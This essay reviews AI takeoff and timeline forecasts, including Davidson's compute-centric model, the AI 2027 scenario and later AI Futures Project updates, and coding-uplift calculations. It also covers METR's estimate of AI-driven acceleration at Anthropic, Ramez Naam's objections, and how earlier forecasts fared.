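Tom Davidson, whose later estimates of r appeared above, published a "compute-centric" model of takeoff in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. In the model, AI takes over more of the tasks in software and chip research as training runs grow and methods improve. This leads to better software and chips, which help AI take over further tasks sooner. The tasks that still need people limit the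 benefit, much as in Amdahl's law. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. But he had to assume how quickly the automated share of tasks would grow, because nobody had measured it.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. In 2027, AI takes over all the coding, which makes algorithmic progress only about 4 times as fast, partly because experiments still need chips. AI then takes over the rest of the research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

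Eli Lifland and his co-authors didn't expect events to follow this schedule exactly. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. Its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but faster than their medians by the time they published it. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than people was 2030.

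The project's forecasts have since moved a long way in both directions.

| Published | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding, in the AI 2027 story | Early 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, in the project's new model | May 2031 |
| Same period | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
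| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the authors | 2027 |

The May 2031 date comes from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), which also reports the same model's date for superintelligence, July 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 to mid-2028.

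The milestones in the table also differ. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The latest forecast is earlier than the April one even though it is for a more capable system.

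### How AI assistance becomes a date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Each extends the trend in something measurable today to the level the forecasters expect an automated coder to reach.

The oldest method uses METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take a person. Years of data are available for this measure. But nobody knows how long the time horizon must be before a company can do without its engineers, and forecasters disagree about whether its growth will speed up.

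The second method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an automated coder to earn. Revenue is hard to fake, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on capability.

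Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer the third method, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V is the target and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

t = d × log<sub>2</sub>((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were an uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. These inputs imply that the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

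Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, would add less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, and the evidence for it is thin. According to the AI Futures Project, staff surveys at Anthropic put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another released seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because the second model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

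The two surveys aren't closely comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean. The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time unless it had grown. This is true if staff exaggerate the part of the uplift above 1 by a constant factor, since correcting for that would shrink 0.25 and 3 in proportion. But exaggerating the whole uplift by a constant factor would affect the doubling time. If both answers were 20% too high, the true uplift would have started close to 1, and the part above 1 would have doubled much more often.

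A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures what engineers achieve with AI, so even a very large uplift doesn't show that AI could do the work without them. If AI makes an engineer 20 times as fast but the engineer has to catch one serious mistake a day, the company still needs engineers. In their full model, the forecasters try to account for this by estimating the share of coding tasks AI can do and assuming that the share eventually reaches 100%.

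### How far the date moves when the inputs change

The next table uses the same rule to calculate how many months AI would take to make engineers 10 times as fast. The rows and columns cover defensible values, given how much estimates of current uplift vary.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 32 |
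| 2.5 | 9 | 13 | 26 |

Two forecasters working in December 2026 could apply the same rule and still disagree about when uplift will reach tenfold. If one believes that uplift is 2.5 and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, the forecast is January 2028. If the other believes that uplift is 1.5 and that the excess doubles every ten months, the forecast is June 2030. The difference comes from their estimates of current uplift, which nobody has measured well, and of how fast it is growing.

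Errors in estimates of today's uplift and its growth rate can reinforce each other, because forecasters estimate the growth rate partly from today's level. Suppose uplift was 1.25 in September 2025. If it reached 2.5 by August 2026, uplift minus 1 doubled every 4.3 months, and at that rate tenfold uplift would be 11 months away. If it reached only 1.5, uplift minus 1 doubled once in 11 months, and tenfold uplift would be 46 months away. Lowering the estimate for August 2026 from 2.5 to 1.5 therefore pushes the forecast date back by almost three years.

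This rule's inputs are much too imprecise to support a forecast that names a month. A range of two or three years would fit them better, and even that assumes growth stays steady.

Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that the three methods gave nearly the same date in August, because he guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose the inputs to all three, and his general sense of how fast AI is moving could have influenced each guess. The forecasters admit that this may have happened unconsciously. They also disclose that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his own inputs.

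### What METR's report changed

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This was five months earlier than AI 2027 had forecast. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

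They used several methods to reach this conclusion.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
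| Use a simple model of Davidson's, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the project's full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These results aren't independent. Most of them use data on Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. If that estimate is wrong, many of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

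Another weakness of the February date is that it relies on futures the full model treated as unlikely. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The forecasters kept only the few possible futures that matched. This is sensible if the world has taken one of those unlikely paths, but such a large surprise may also mean that the model is wrong, in which case its unlikely futures would be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

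At the low end of METR's range, AI would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated the same speedup for the spring, when the project's standard model put takeoff about two years away. METR's range is therefore consistent with little change since then.

METR also reported no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, which supports the earlier dates. However, Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't judge the reasoning because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the obstacles from the report.

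### Other forecasts and what they refer to

Forecasts that seem to disagree often concern different events. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a goal, and the company expects people to supervise the system. When Sam Altman announced the goal, he warned that OpenAI might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. By October he thought this was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they could be right even if every company kept people in charge.

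Clark changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, P-Zero Research's test of research judgement. It compares AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks based on real AI development, such as preparing training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. AI's score for research judgement had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. But the test measures how well AI designs experiments and uses the results when given a problem, not whether it can choose a problem worth solving. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research did badly even when given a question.

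A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and others is more cautious. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it describes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be a large change, but people might still choose the projects and judge the results.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers slowed down. He argues that people should prepare for both outcomes, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

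The slowest forecast here comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. That standard covers far more than AI research, so the definition explains part of the gap from Clark's dates. The survey also predates METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

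### Naam's objection from real work

The strongest disagreement about current evidence comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he then compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI does real work inside their companies. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were about nine hours and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times as long. By his comparison, AI 2027's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

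A hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings, so fast exponential growth could make up for it within a few years. But Naam also found that between June and October, the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

An 80% success rate is hard to reach in real work because some requests are unclear or impossible. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, regardless of their length, AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for this and says that his conclusions hold across a range of adjustments. Greenblatt used a 50% success rate instead and estimated, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that the horizon on AI companies' internal tasks was only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's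 tests.

Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals and some of its rapid improvement was catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they left AI's exact share open. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

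Naam's data and METR's could both be right. Researchers can divide a week's work into 15-minute pieces and give many of them to AI, which could make the whole company considerably faster. But they still have to divide the work, check the pieces and put them together. Naam's figures therefore count more against the claim that AI will replace researchers in 2027 than against the claim that it speeds up research now.

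### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that someone who read the essay without checking the date might take it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the four years after it was written. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so this isn't an independent assessment.

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions to allow a more systematic check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the project gave a range of 70–90%. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

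They also used the pace to calculate new dates. The story reaches full automation of coding about 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the story's pace, this would take 2.33 years, until about August 2027, and at 60%, until early 2028. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the story's pace, though they expected slower growth in training computation and staff to slow progress further.

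Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. This result matters most for takeoff, but the average score of 65% concealed it because that score came mainly from things like benchmarks and data-centre construction. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story. The authors replied that frontier companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, was now above it.

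AI 2027 also got some events wrong. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would have brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security the scenario describes. However, they think its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was nearly right.

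Forecasts made in 2026 have more often been too low. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team didn't expect a substantial acceleration before it investigated Anthropic. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was still about 2030. Whether these forecasts were badly wrong depends on where the actual acceleration falls in METR's estimated range, since a value near the bottom would fit Greenblatt's forecast.

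Greenblatt also underestimated AI on software tasks that a computer can check easily and cheaply. He had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long and could be more than 100 times. Todd overestimated AI, but by less. He estimated that Mythos Preview would manage tasks of about six hours with 80% success, while the chart Naam reproduces shows four hours.

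Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which Dario Amodei has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. It gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all but said more precise ones would have been better. In August 2026, people were still involved in every area of research that Anthropic measured, so the forecast will probably be wrong unless progress is even faster than Lifland and his colleagues expect.

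Future forecasts may be harder to grade. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. If companies pause for safety and the milestone comes late, the forecasters could reasonably blame the pause. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would explain only a small miss, but a law requiring every developer to wait between models could explain a much larger one.

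### Why most of the models leave out chips

Davidson's 2023 model lets AI speed up chip research and includes a delay before better chips come into use. The AI Futures Project's model takes the growth in computing power as given and doesn't let AI speed up the design or production of chips. The other forecasts from 2026 are trend extrapolations, company goals or personal judgements, and none of them calculates how long it takes to design, manufacture and install a new chip.

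Leaving out AI's work on chips makes the longest takeoffs look too likely, because a long takeoff would give AI years to improve chips. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, thinks that including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. He adjusts for it by hand, capping takeoff at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. He also gives a 25% chance that unknown delays will make takeoff last at least six months. Lifland shortens his forecast for similar reasons.

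In August, the project added one delay to its forecasting model by simulating the leading company's training run, since a better training method has no effect until someone uses it to train a model. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely.

AI's help with chip design hardly matters to a forecast of takeoff in 2027, because chips that engineers start designing now would arrive too late. Developers will have to use chips that already exist or are far along in development, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how much AI improves software. A forecast for the 2030s allows time for several generations of chips, and leaving them out could change its date by years.
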